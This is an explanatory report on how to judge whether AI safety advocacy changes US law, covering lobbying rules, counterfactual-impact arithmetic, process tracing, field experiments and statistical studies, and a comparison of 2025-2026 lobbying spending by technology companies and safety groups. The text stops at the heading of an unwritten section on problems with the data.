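# Measuring the influence of AI safety advocacy

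## What does it mean for advocacy to have made a difference?

AI safety advocacy is the attempt to get governments to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as someone using an AI system to build a biological weapon or cripple a power grid, or people losing control of the systems themselves. Safety advocates are the organisations and donors who press governments on these risks, not groups concerned only with AI's effects on privacy, jobs or copyright. In the United States they include Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and PauseAI US. Most of the laws they want would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Such laws might require these companies to publish safety plans or report serious incidents.

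Day to day, the work looks much like lobbying on any other subject. Advocates meet legislators' staff, draft model bills, suggest edits to other people's bills and brief officials on the technology. They also run petitions, protests and advertising, and some spend money on elections.

Under US law, an organisation's tax status determines how much it may lobby and campaign. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may lobby only a limited amount and may not campaign for or against candidates. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and may also campaign, as long as campaigning is not its primary activity, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025). Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not deductible, according to the IRS, the US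 tax agency.

Charities can choose to have a formula set their lobbying limit. Under the formula, they may spend 20% of their first $500,000 of expenditure on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year, which a charity reaches at a budget of $17 million. Chung cites a 2012 finding that fewer than 2% of eligible charities make this choice. The others face a vaguer rule that lobbying be "no substantial part" of their activities, which the IRS applies by considering staff and volunteer hours as well as spending.

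The legal definition of lobbying is also narrower than the everyday one. It covers contacting legislators about legislation and urging the public to contact them, but generally not nonpartisan research or testimony that a legislature has officially requested. A charity can therefore spend a lot on explaining AI risk in Washington and report very little lobbying, so lobbying totals understate what safety advocates do.

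A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates. Super PACs grew out of two court rulings in 2010. They may not give money to candidates or parties, or coordinate their spending with them. They must report their donors, but the original source of the money can stay hidden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. The Federal Election Commission also bars them from taking money from foreign nationals and federal contractors (*Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*).

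### From activity to risk

A group that claims to have made a difference could mean any of four things. It may have been active, by holding meetings, publishing drafts or running advertisements. It may have influenced a decision, getting an official or legislator to do something they would not otherwise have done. It may have changed policy, meaning the law or rule that finally took effect. Or it may have reduced the risk that prompted its advocacy. Annual reports are full of activity because it is easy to count, although donors mostly care about risk, which nobody can observe directly.

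Each step in this chain can fail. *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012), an article in a public health journal, treats counts of visits to policymakers as necessary but far from sufficient for judging a campaign, because they show little about what the policymaker then thought or did. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) takes influence to mean an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences, which is a causal notion, and argues that activity is a poor guide to it. Groups sometimes lobby hard to attract new members or satisfy existing ones, with little hope of changing the outcome. A group can also have influence while doing almost nothing. For example, the European Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react to any reform of agricultural subsidies, and it can trim its proposals before any lobbying begins.

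Advocates can also have influence without producing policy. An advocate might persuade a committee chair to strengthen the whistleblower protections in a bill that then fails in the other chamber.

Finally, a policy may do little to reduce risk. A law can require only what companies already do, go unenforced, or be undone later. Teles and Schmitt (2011), in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, contrast the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which looked momentous at the time but was gradually undone, with airline deregulation, which created interests that kept it in place. They also describe how a law can matter more than its text suggests, as when state welfare reforms in the 1980s and early 1990s emboldened politicians to attempt a national one. The value of a law therefore depends partly on what happens years after it passes, when most of the campaign's evaluators have stopped work.

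### Counterfactual impact and contribution

The counterfactual impact of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Contribution is a weaker standard, which a group meets if it was one of the causes of an outcome, even if the outcome would have happened anyway.

Imagine a chamber of 80 members in which a bill needs 41 votes and gets 50. Three groups each won over four members who would otherwise have voted no. Without any one of the groups the bill still passes, with 46 votes, so no single group had a counterfactual impact on its passage. Without all three it fails, with 38. Each group can truthfully claim to have contributed, and the three together made the law happen. (How to split the credit among them is a problem of its own.)

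A law that advocates win would usually have come eventually without them. In late 2020, LEEP, a charity that works to end the use of lead paint, tested paint in Malawi and took the results to the country's Bureau of Standards, which committed to start implementing regulation (LEEP 2021). When LEEP estimated the value of this work, it assumed that regulation would otherwise have come nine years later. It therefore counted only nine years of children's exposure, and it said it was unsure of that figure. Similarly, if Congress would have passed an AI rule two years after a state passed a similar one, the state's advocates gained two years of protection in that state, plus any effect their law had on the content of the federal one.

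### The basic formula

Animal Ask, a research group that studies which campaigns animal advocates should run, divides a policy's chance of success into a baseline, which is the chance it would have had without the extra effort, and whatever lobbying adds. Call that addition the lift. The expected impact of a campaign is then

impact = (p₁ − p₀) × V − H

where p₁ is the probability of the policy with the campaign, p₀ the probability without it, V the value of the policy if it passes, and H the harm the campaign does along the way.

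Giving What We Can's *Political change*, an older research page from an organisation that encourages effective giving, uses the same two main ingredients and adds a warning about displacement. A government that spends more on mosquito nets usually takes the money from another health programme, so the gain is the good the nets do minus the good the other programme would have done. In AI policy, the scarce resource is more likely to be political attention than money. Teles and Schmitt observe that a modest law often satisfies politicians that they have dealt with a problem and leaves grassroots campaigners too tired to push for more. A weak AI law could therefore displace a strong one by making legislators less willing to act again.

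If a campaign costs $2 million and raises a bill's chance of passing from 20% to 24%, the expected cost per additional law is $50 million ($2 million divided by 0.04). Twenty-five such campaigns, each for a different bill, would cost $50 million in total. On average, six of the bills would pass, compared with five without the campaigns.

A list of victories therefore tells readers little about a campaign's influence. If the campaign's bill passes, the chance that the campaign tipped it is only about one in six (assuming that the campaign never turns a win into a loss). A group that accurately reports spending $2 million and getting a law has understated the expected cost of an additional law by a factor of 25. Failure is just as uninformative, because the campaigns behind the 19 of the 25 bills that fail may have been exactly as good as the others.

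Now suppose we know only that the lift is between half a point and ten points. The cost per law then ranges from $400 million at half a point to $20 million at ten points. A donor who thinks the law is worth $100 million should pay for the campaign only if the lift is above two points, which is well inside the range.

Lerner (2020), in *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, ran this kind of calculation with ranges instead of single numbers, for a hypothetical programme of lobbying the US Congress on neglected issues. Lerner assumed 95% ranges of $20,000 to $10 million for the cost per policy, zero to five points for the lift, and one to 100 million disability-adjusted life years (each equal to one lost year of healthy life) for the policy's value, V. Lerner also allowed a 10% chance that the policy would turn out to be harmful. The median result was a respectable $879 per healthy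 year gained, but the 95% interval ran from below zero, where the policy does net harm, to almost $28 million, which is too wide to guide giving. Much of that width comes from V, which alone spans eight orders of magnitude.

The distribution of lifts across policies is also open to dispute. A reader who built similar models at the charity evaluator Founders Pledge replied that lifts might cluster at two extremes, with some policies close to hopeless and others nearly certain to pass if a campaigner spends the right amount in the right way. Lerner agreed that the bell curve was probably not the best choice. If the reader is right, the choice of issue matters more than the quality of the lobbying.

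All of these figures are averages, calculated by dividing total cost by total effect. The marginal impact, which is the effect of the next dollar or hour, can be quite different. If the first $1 million of the campaign above produced three points of lift and the second produced one, the average cost is still $50 million per law, but the second million produced its lift at a cost of $100 million per law. Later money can also look much more effective than early money, since a new group may spend its first year becoming known to legislative staff and see the results only in its third. A strong record is therefore weak evidence about what a further donation would do.

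### Why the lift is hard to know

Detecting that a campaign raised a bill's chance of passing from 20% to 24%, with the usual standards of confidence, would require roughly 1,700 comparable bills with a campaign and 1,700 without. But each law happens only once, and researchers can at best find pairs of similar cases. Teles and Schmitt compare the US campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions, which were both enormous and used similar strategies. Health care reform became law in 2010, while the carbon cap bill never reached the Senate floor, and Teles and Schmitt think luck may explain most of the difference.

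Pooling many campaigns helps less than one would hope. Animal Ask searched the academic literature and found 16 studies that estimate how often lobbying succeeds. In the 14 that only observed real campaigns, the success rates clustered oddly close to 50%. Animal Ask tentatively suggests that most issues have organised groups on both sides, so one group's win is another's loss and the average is close to 50% however effective lobbying is. Interest groups also prefer campaigns they expect to win, which inflates their success rates. Only one study isolated the effect of lobbying. In that field experiment in New Hampshire, 50% of the legislators who received emails from an anti-smoking coalition voted to pass a smoke-free workplace bill, compared with 42% of those who did not receive them. The experiment measured individual votes, and whether an eight-point increase changes a bill's outcome depends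 on how close the count is.

Advocacy groups rarely act alone, and a law can have causes far removed from the lobbying for it. For example, Teles and Schmitt trace the 2010 health reform partly to academic work on hospital costs and to political organising unrelated to health.

Opponents also respond. Flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everyone did it. Lerner warns that lobbying on an uncontested issue can provoke opposition, and opponents with more money may win. Comparing a bill's prospects before and after a campaign can therefore be misleading. Suppose a bill starts the year with a 20% chance of passing, an industry campaign alone would have cut that to 10%, and safety advocates hold it at 14%. The bill's chances fell six points during the advocates' campaign, but the advocates left them four points higher than they would otherwise have been, the same effect as in the example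 above. Dür makes the general point that a group that fails to get what it wants may still have prevented something worse.

A lot of influence is private, and when a closed-door conversation changes a clause, the public record doesn't show why. Dür cautions researchers not to treat a lack of proof of influence as proof that there was none. Participants are unreliable witnesses because lobbyists are tempted to exaggerate their role and officials are tempted to deny that anyone swayed them. Researchers' methods for working around these problems have had mixed success.

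The effect of advocacy is probably hardest to judge when a bill is blocked. Lerner concludes, with 70% confidence, that a dollar spent against a proposal does more than a dollar spent for it. Animal Ask suspects that this may be partly an illusion. Most proposals fail anyway, so a group that opposes one will usually look powerful even if it did nothing. The most effective blocking keeps an idea from ever becoming a bill, which leaves no vote, no text and often no record that anyone tried. In AI policy, companies try to block safety bills, and safety advocates try to block federal preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws on AI. Coefficient Giving's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, written when the funder was first deciding whether to pay for policy work, reports that the largest claims of impact the funder came across were generally the hardest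 to check.

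## How can anyone tell whether lobbying changed a law?

To find out whether lobbying changed a law, researchers can trace how its provisions got there, or they can look for patterns across many laws, legislators or campaigns. Tracing a law's history suits AI policy, because there are few AI laws so far and each has an unusual history, but it rarely shows what would have happened without the lobbying. Comparing many cases can give a better estimate of that, but usually for lobbyists in general, whose funding comes mostly from business, and seldom for the group a donor wants to evaluate.

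### Process tracing

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case by checking the evidence that each rival explanation predicts. Suppose a safety group says that the whistleblower clause in a state AI law came from its memo. An investigator first lists the other possible explanations, such as that the sponsor's staff wrote the clause themselves, copied it from another state or got it from a different group. The investigator then works out which records (emails, tracked changes, calendar entries) should exist if each explanation is true, and looks for those that would be expected under some explanations but not others. A meeting between the group and the sponsor is almost no evidence for the group's claim, because the sponsor of a prominent AI bill probably meets most people who ask.

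Political scientists sort evidence into four tests, according to how much passing or failing each one changes confidence in a claim. Straw-in-the-wind evidence slightly raises or lowers that confidence without settling the question. An annual plan in which the group listed whistleblowers as a priority would be an example. A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, although passing proves little. The memo must be older than the clause, for instance, but memos from a dozen other groups may be older too. A smoking gun nearly proves the claim, while failing to find one means little. An email in which a staff member pastes the memo's text into the draft would count, but staff seldom write such emails and outsiders seldom see them. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the rest. A complete drafting file, showing every suggestion received and the one the drafter used, might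 qualify. Evaluators rarely have evidence this strong, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods.

An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) explains that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian logic. Under that logic, evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The table uses invented probabilities for each test and assumes an investigator who starts out 30% confident that the clause came from the group.

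| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence after finding it | Confidence after looking and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | 98% | 50% | 46% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
| Doubly decisive | 98% | 1% | 98% | 1% |

Real evidence often falls between these rows. Say the investigator, still at 30%, finds a memo from the group with the same wording as the clause, dated before the bill. Such a memo should turn up with probability 0.6 if the clause came from the group (advocates also pass on wording by phone, and lose files) and with probability 0.1 if it did not. Bayes' rule then gives

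(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

Out of 100 such cases, the group would be the source in 30, and 18 of those would produce a matching memo. Seven of the other 70 would too. So 18 of the 25 memos, or 72%, would come from cases where the claim is true.

Suppose that a law school had published a model clause with the same wording a year earlier. The group could have copied it into the memo, and the sponsor's staff could have copied it into the bill without reading the memo. A match would then be much more likely even if the group had no effect. If the probability of a match without any effect rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the investigator's confidence that the group had an effect falls from 72% to 39%. If it rises to 0.6, the match is no evidence of influence, and confidence returns to 30%. An investigator who thinks there is a 50% chance that such a common source exists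 should use 0.25, the average of 0.1 and 0.4, which gives a confidence of 51%. AI bills are probably prone to this problem, since advocates, companies and legislative staff tend to read the same published frameworks.

Even if the group supplied the clause, the staff might otherwise have written something similar. If there was a 50% chance of that, a 72% chance that the group supplied the clause becomes a 36% chance that the group made the difference. Process tracing is therefore better at establishing that a group contributed to a law than that the law would have been different without the group.

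Its other weakness is that every number in the calculation is a judgement, and an evaluator paid by the group may choose generous ones. Writing the numbers down before opening the files helps. Doing the job properly also takes a lot of work. In a 1999 study, Nina Tannenwald traced America's non-use of nuclear weapons after 1945 to a taboo. She had to show from official documents, memoirs and biographies that the bombings of Japan had horrified people, that the reaction was widespread, and that it had hardened into a norm among policymakers. She then had to weigh the taboo against other reasons for restraint. Few advocacy groups could pay for one clause of a law to be studied in that much detail.

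### Testimony and text

The obvious way to look for evidence of influence is to interview lobbyists, officials and legislative staff about who mattered, follow up the names they give, and check whether people with different interests agree. For a study published in 2000, Richard Hoefer surveyed 127 groups in Washington about how often they succeeded in influencing social welfare regulations. Such answers probably overstate success, since Animal Ask cites research in which lobbyists rated their own success higher than objective data supported. A company lobbyist who blames a safety group for a clause is a more reliable source than the group itself, although that lobbyist may also exaggerate the group's influence to justify next year's budget.

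Interviews work better for finding out who took part than for determining how much credit each participant deserves. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials in Washington and asked them to name the major players on each side of an issue. After two or three interviews on an issue, further ones typically added no new names. The researchers also followed news and official websites for four years to learn who got what they wanted.

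If a bill's drafts survive, an investigator can collect every dated version and every dated memo or model bill that advocates sent. The next step is to find the wording that first appears in each version and look for it in the advocates' documents. The last step, which is easy to skip, is to search existing laws, company policies and academic papers for an earlier source of the same wording.

Software can do much of the matching. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, represented each section of a bill as a vector of word frequencies and measured how alike two sections were by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A cosine of 1 means the sections use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means they have no words in common. Kang compared bills with one another, but the arithmetic would be the same for comparing a bill with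 a lobbyist's draft.

The exercise showed why researchers should follow provisions rather than whole bills. A 2008 energy bill would have extended a tax credit for solar power. The bill failed, but Congress later put the extension into the law that bailed out the financial industry. A researcher who tracked only the energy bill would have recorded the solar lobby's success as a defeat.

Word counts, however, barely register the difference between "shall" and "may", which can decide whether a safety requirement binds anyone. They also miss clauses that lobbying removed, because there is no shared wording to find. Matching text may also overstate what a group changed. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013), a review of the statistical literature, reports that lobbyists mostly approach legislators who already agree with them or are undecided. A sympathetic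 legislator who copies a memo may already have wanted the clause, in which case the memo mainly saved staff the work of drafting it.

Federal agencies leave a fuller record than legislatures do. Before issuing a rule they must generally publish a proposal, invite written comments from the public and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI (a docket is the public file on one proposed rule or request for information). They dropped comments under two pages, near-identical ones from mass campaigns and some others, then counted the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664. Civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length, and universities cited 2.4 times as many.

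These figures measure participation, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what effect the citations had on regulators. Many of the dockets have not produced a regulation whose text they could check. Their civil society category also combines safety advocates with every other kind of non-profit. A donor can conclude that non-profits file better-documented comments than companies do, but not that those comments changed anything.

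An agency can visibly respond to a comment without changing its rule. In research that Tran and colleagues summarise, Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule did not change. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. An AI safety group that finds its comment cited in a final rule still needs to compare the rule with the proposal to see whether the text changed.

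### Comparing wishes with outcomes

Preference attainment measures influence by comparing what a group asked for with the final law. Researchers place both on one scale and measure the distance between them. If a safety group wants a maximum fine of $10 million for breaking an AI law, a trade association wants no fine, and the law sets the maximum at $4 million, the safety group gets 40% of what it wanted and the trade association gets 60%.

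The scores measure success rather than influence, although they look precise and can be applied to hundreds of groups. If the sponsor planned a $4 million fine from the start, neither side changed the outcome. If the sponsor would have dropped the fine under industry pressure had the safety group not lobbied, the group deserves credit for all $4 million. Measuring the change from the first draft helps a little, although sponsors often write first drafts with the likely reactions in mind. Groups can also raise their scores by asking only for what they expect to get. Animal Ask adds that the results of these studies depend on the scale the researcher chooses.

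Baumgartner and colleagues conducted the largest study of who gets what they want in Washington. To avoid the usual focus on famous cases, they drew organisations at random from the disclosure reports that lobbyists must file, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue that had crossed their desk. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to how much Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities. They counted 214 sides, meaning sets of people who wanted the same outcome on an issue, and 2,221 major participants, about 40% of whom were government officials.

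Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and failed campaigns, according to the summary of the book at Chicago Reference. Defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. Policymakers have little attention to spare, and defenders can win by raising doubts about what a change would bring. They often don't need to mobilise, according to the Cato Institute's review. When policy did change, it tended to change substantially.

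This suggests that AI safety advocates who want a new law are more likely to fail than succeed. But when they defend state AI laws against federal preemption, they have the advantage of the status quo.

Frank Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors that his team found no correlation between money spent and which side won. This doesn't show that lobbying money has no effect, because the two sides of an issue usually had similar resources, as de Figueiredo and Richter note. Companies, citizen groups and officials turned up on both sides. If each side's spending moved a bill's chances by ten percentage points in its own direction, the effects would cancel out and the data would show no link between money and results, yet either side would lose ten points if it stopped spending. An AI fight in which nearly all the money came from one side would fall outside the pattern that the study observed.

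*Informational Lobbying*, Lerner's review for altruistic donors, concludes with 80% confidence that richer groups are generally no more likely to win than their poorer opponents. It also concludes, with 65% confidence, that lobbying works better when the public is not paying attention. If so, lessons from obscure issues will apply less well to AI as it becomes more prominent.

The sample also omits proposals that nobody dared to make, because it contains only issues on which somebody was lobbying. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review by Bombardini and Trebbi, lists the effect of lobbying on which policies get chosen and advanced at all as one of the field's main unresolved problems.

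### Field experiments

In a field experiment, a group contacts randomly chosen legislators, so any later difference between them and the rest, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the contact. Daniel Bergan's New Hampshire experiment on a smoke-free workplace bill compared 72 legislators who received emails with 71 who did not. The two groups differed by eight points on passing the bill and by 14 points in an earlier vote on whether to set it aside, when 62% of the emailed group and 48% of the others took the bill's side.

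Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. On the raw percentages, they run from about −8 to +24 points for the eight-point gap and from about −2 to +30 for the 14-point gap. Animal Ask also notes that nobody has repeated the experiment in another state, on another issue or with other kinds of officials. The only other experiment in its review asked 399 state legislators how they would react to an imaginary email from constituents. About a third said they would vote for the bill in question, but the survey had no control group and no way to check what they would really have done.

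Experiments on access to legislators are easier to run than experiments on their votes. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal political group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action emailed 191 offices in the House of Representatives to request meetings with the group's local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The researchers grouped similar offices in threes and picked one at random from each group. The emails to the 64 chosen offices described the visitors as donors, and those to the other 127 described them as constituents.

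Eight of the 64 offices that saw the word "donors" (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 that did not see it (2.4%). Including the next most senior staff raises the figures to 18.8% and 5.5%. The word got CREDO Action's visitors meetings with more senior people but not more meetings overall, since 52% of the offices that saw it agreed to some meeting, compared with 57% of the others.

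The experiment is good evidence that donors get better access, but it is only weak evidence that access changes laws. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, and the share was the same in both groups. Several of the offices that later cosponsored it had never answered the meeting request, and the bill never came to a vote. Kalla and Broockman conclude that their results reveal little about legislative outcomes.

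A safety group could run such an experiment itself by choosing at random which legislators to brief on an AI bill. But it would have to skip some legislators it might have persuaded, which few campaigners would accept on a bill they care about. The comparison would also understate the effect of the briefings if legislators who were briefed persuaded some who were not.

### Statistical models

Without experiments, researchers have to estimate the effect of lobbying from records of who spent what and what happened next. De Figueiredo and Richter describe why simple correlations fail. Organisations tend to lobby at a steady rate (in one study, 92% of the firms that lobbied in one year did so again the next), so there is little variation to learn from. Influence also has causes that no dataset records, such as a lobbyist's skill, and groups prefer to lobby on issues where they expect to win.

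Researchers get around these problems by looking for something that changes lobbying but does not otherwise affect the outcome. De Figueiredo and Brian Silverman used the overhead rates that universities charge on research grants. A higher rate gives a university more reason to lobby for earmarks, sums that Congress sets aside for a named recipient. Universities negotiate the rates with government agencies, not with the legislators who hand out earmarks. De Figueiredo and Silverman predicted each university's lobbying from its overhead rate and other factors, and found that more predicted lobbying went with larger earmarks only for universities whose local legislator sat on an appropriations committee. This result depends on the assumption that overhead rates affect earmarks only through lobbying, which researchers cannot fully test with the data.

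It is hard to think of an equivalent for AI safety groups. Their budgets probably grow when donors think the politics looks promising, which is also when bills are more likely to pass.

Other studies with clean designs don't measure whether a law changed. One study in the review found that the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a senator fell by 23% after that senator left office. This shows that clients pay for connections, but not whether those connections changed any policy.

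Kang studied whether policies became law, using 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 (8.4%) were enacted. Kang modeled coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy companies as four coalitions, each choosing how much to spend for or against each policy. Disclosure reports give only total spending, so Kang inferred how each coalition divided its money among policies by assuming that it spends on a policy until another dollar would bring in no more than a dollar of expected benefit.

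On average, all this lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points, partly because opposing coalitions cancelled out about 20% of each other's direct effects. But even a coalition without rivals would have had to spend $3 million or more to change a policy's chances by 1.2 points, which is at least $250 million per additional policy. Lobbying could still be profitable because the average policy was worth over $500 million to a coalition, so 1.2 points were worth about $6 million. Kang estimates average returns of 137–152%.

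A safety donor cannot use this price, because it describes energy companies nearly two decades ago and depends on those companies spending as the model assumes. The model does not include environmental groups as players, so it does not estimate the effect of a dollar spent by a non-profit. The whole field has this bias towards business. Companies and trade associations account for over 84% of interest groups' federal lobbying spending, and issue or ideological membership groups for 2%, according to a study that de Figueiredo and Richter cite.

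The tiny average effect does not show that lobbying is harmless either. In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, a summary for general readers, Kang (2015) warns that a ban on lobbying might still change policy a great deal, since lobbyists can also shape which proposals Congress discusses and keep others off the agenda.

### Similar campaigns and forecasts

A simpler approach is to find cases that resemble the one in question in everything except the lobbying, and use their success rate as the baseline. The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar enough. When Animal Ask looked at animal welfare bills in two Australian parliaments, every bill that the government introduced had passed and every bill from other members had failed. Comparing bills on the same subject without accounting for who introduced them would have been badly misleading. Animal Ask expects this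 pattern to be weaker in the United States, where parties have less control over their members.

Base rates are still a useful check on ambitious claims. Over 70% of the energy policies Kang studied never reached the floor of either chamber. If an AI group says that its federal proposal had an even chance before it got involved, it needs to explain why the proposal was so unusual. But comparing campaigns is a weak test of one campaign's effect, because similar campaigns can have different outcomes through luck, as Teles and Schmitt suspect happened with health care and carbon.

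Forecasts can supply a baseline for a particular bill. An evaluator can ask a panel how likely the bill is to become law before a campaign starts, and ask again when it ends. If the estimate rises from 20% to 35%, though, an election or an AI accident during the campaign could account for the whole increase. The evaluator can avoid this problem by asking the panel at the outset for two forecasts, one with the campaign and one without, but only one of them can be checked against what happens. A funder with several similar bills to choose from could pick at random which to support, so that forecasts of both kinds could be checked. It would still take a lot of bills to tell a good forecaster of small differences from a bad one.

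Prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, produce such forecasts continuously. Rode used one to study the Waxman-Markey bill, a proposal to cap carbon emissions that Congress considered in 2009 and 2010. Rode combined the market's forecasts with changes in companies' value to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose from the bill, and found that those with more at stake spent more on lobbying. Estimating the spending's effect on the bill again required a model of lobbying as a contest. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that a study of the same bill in *Nature Climate Change* found lobbying by firms that expected to lose money significantly more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain. If the same holds for AI, companies that expect a safety law to hurt them would have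 more influence per dollar than companies that expect to benefit.

Animal Ask turned to forecasts after finding too little in the academic literature. A single researcher screened about 4,600 database results and read the most promising papers, which left the 16 studies with usable success rates. Animal Ask did not print the individual estimates because it did not want readers to rely on them, and it advises against using published figures in models of a campaign's effect. It may be slightly too strict in saying that only the New Hampshire experiment measured a counterfactual effect, since Kang's model also estimates one, but the review excluded theoretical work such as game theory and accepted only yes-or-no measures of success. The practical advice still holds because Kang's number would be no more useful to a safety group.

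Researchers disagree about whether better studies would fix this. Animal Ask reports that Baumgartner compares the study of lobbying to climate science, which can explain how a system behaves without predicting the weather on a given day. Dür is more hopeful and thinks influence is no harder to measure than many other things political scientists study.

Nobody has yet published a figure suitable for the formula for an AI bill's lift. Animal Ask recommends asking people who know the policy area for estimates, or paying superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The experts may know that a particular committee chair will never allow a vote on the bill, but they have rarely had their judgement scored for accuracy and often dislike giving probabilities. Superforecasters may lack that kind of knowledge about the people involved.

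## How much do safety groups spend on lobbying compared with the technology industry?

In 2025, seven of the technology companies most involved in AI spent roughly 40 times as much on federal lobbying as safety groups did. Other reasonable ways of counting give figures from about 3 times to more than 200 times as much, mainly because nobody has to report how much of their lobbying spending goes to AI.

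The figures come from quarterly reports that organisations file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. An organisation with lobbyists on its staff reports what it spent on lobbying, including fees to outside firms. Those firms separately report what each client paid them. Every report also lists the lobbyists and the subjects and bills they worked on.

### Testing a popular comparison

According to a widely repeated claim, the largest safety group spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025 while the industry spent more than $100 million. The industry figure is about right if one counts enough companies, but the safety group's figure is probably too low.

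*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26.3 million on lobbying, Amazon $17.9 million, Google's parent Alphabet $13.1 million, Microsoft $9.4 million and the chip designer Nvidia $4.9 million. Anthropic spent $3.1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI probably spent about $2.5 million. This estimate is based on *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026), which reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, nearly double the figure a year earlier. Together, the seven companies spent about $77 million in 2025.

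The total exceeds $100 million only when more companies are counted. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) gives more than $105 million for 11 big technology companies. Tallies also differ for individual companies. Raw Story reported that Issue One, a non-profit that works to reduce the influence of money in politics, counted $16.6 million for Alphabet and $10.1 million for Microsoft. That is over $4 million more than DeepLearning.AI's figures for the same two companies.

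The $310,000 figure is harder to accept. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported in its own filing that it spent $230,000 on lobbying from July to September 2024. At that rate, it would have spent $920,000 in 2025. It has since hired an outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, which does not suggest that it was cutting back.

The $310,000 figure for the largest safety group may exclude Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has also lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying. The figure is plausible without that group. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied on catastrophic risks, spent $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second, a rate of about $300,000 a year.

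A comparison with the whole industry should use the safety groups' combined spending. Watchdogs add up the companies' reports each quarter, but the safety groups' total has to be pieced together. Americans for Responsible Innovation's spending at its 2024 rate, plus the Center for AI Policy's first two quarters, comes to almost $1.1 million. Allegiance Strategies (2025), a lobbying firm, reported $30,000 for one quarter's work for the American Security Fund, a non-profit concerned with AI safety and biosecurity, or $120,000 a year at that rate. Allowing another $800,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, ControlAI (which campaigns against building superintelligence) and smaller groups brings the total to about $2 million. The $800,000 is a guess, and the total could easily be off by a factor of two.

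### Spending in 2026

Most of the growth in lobbying spending in 2026 came from the newer companies. Meta remained the biggest spender, with $5.99 million in the second quarter, down 15% from the first, and $5.9 million in the third, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Stan reports that seven large technology companies, including Meta and Nvidia, spent $21.25 million in the second quarter, almost exactly as much as in the first. Over the same period, OpenAI and Anthropic raised their combined spending by 23%, to $3.17 million. By the end of June, Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025.

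The increase continued in the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October review by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. Safety groups would also have had to increase their lobbying spending by nearly 60% over the year to keep the same ratio with these three companies.

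POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Stan's add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have counted the same fees twice by adding the outside firms' reports to the companies' own, or it may have included filings that Stan left out. The percentage increases are probably more reliable than the totals, as long as POGO counted the same way each quarter.

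Safety groups were also expanding. One second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists seven lobbyists, including two former members of Congress, who worked on subjects such as "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". They also lobbied for federal funding for AI alignment and control research, and on several bills about chip exports.

### Problems with the data

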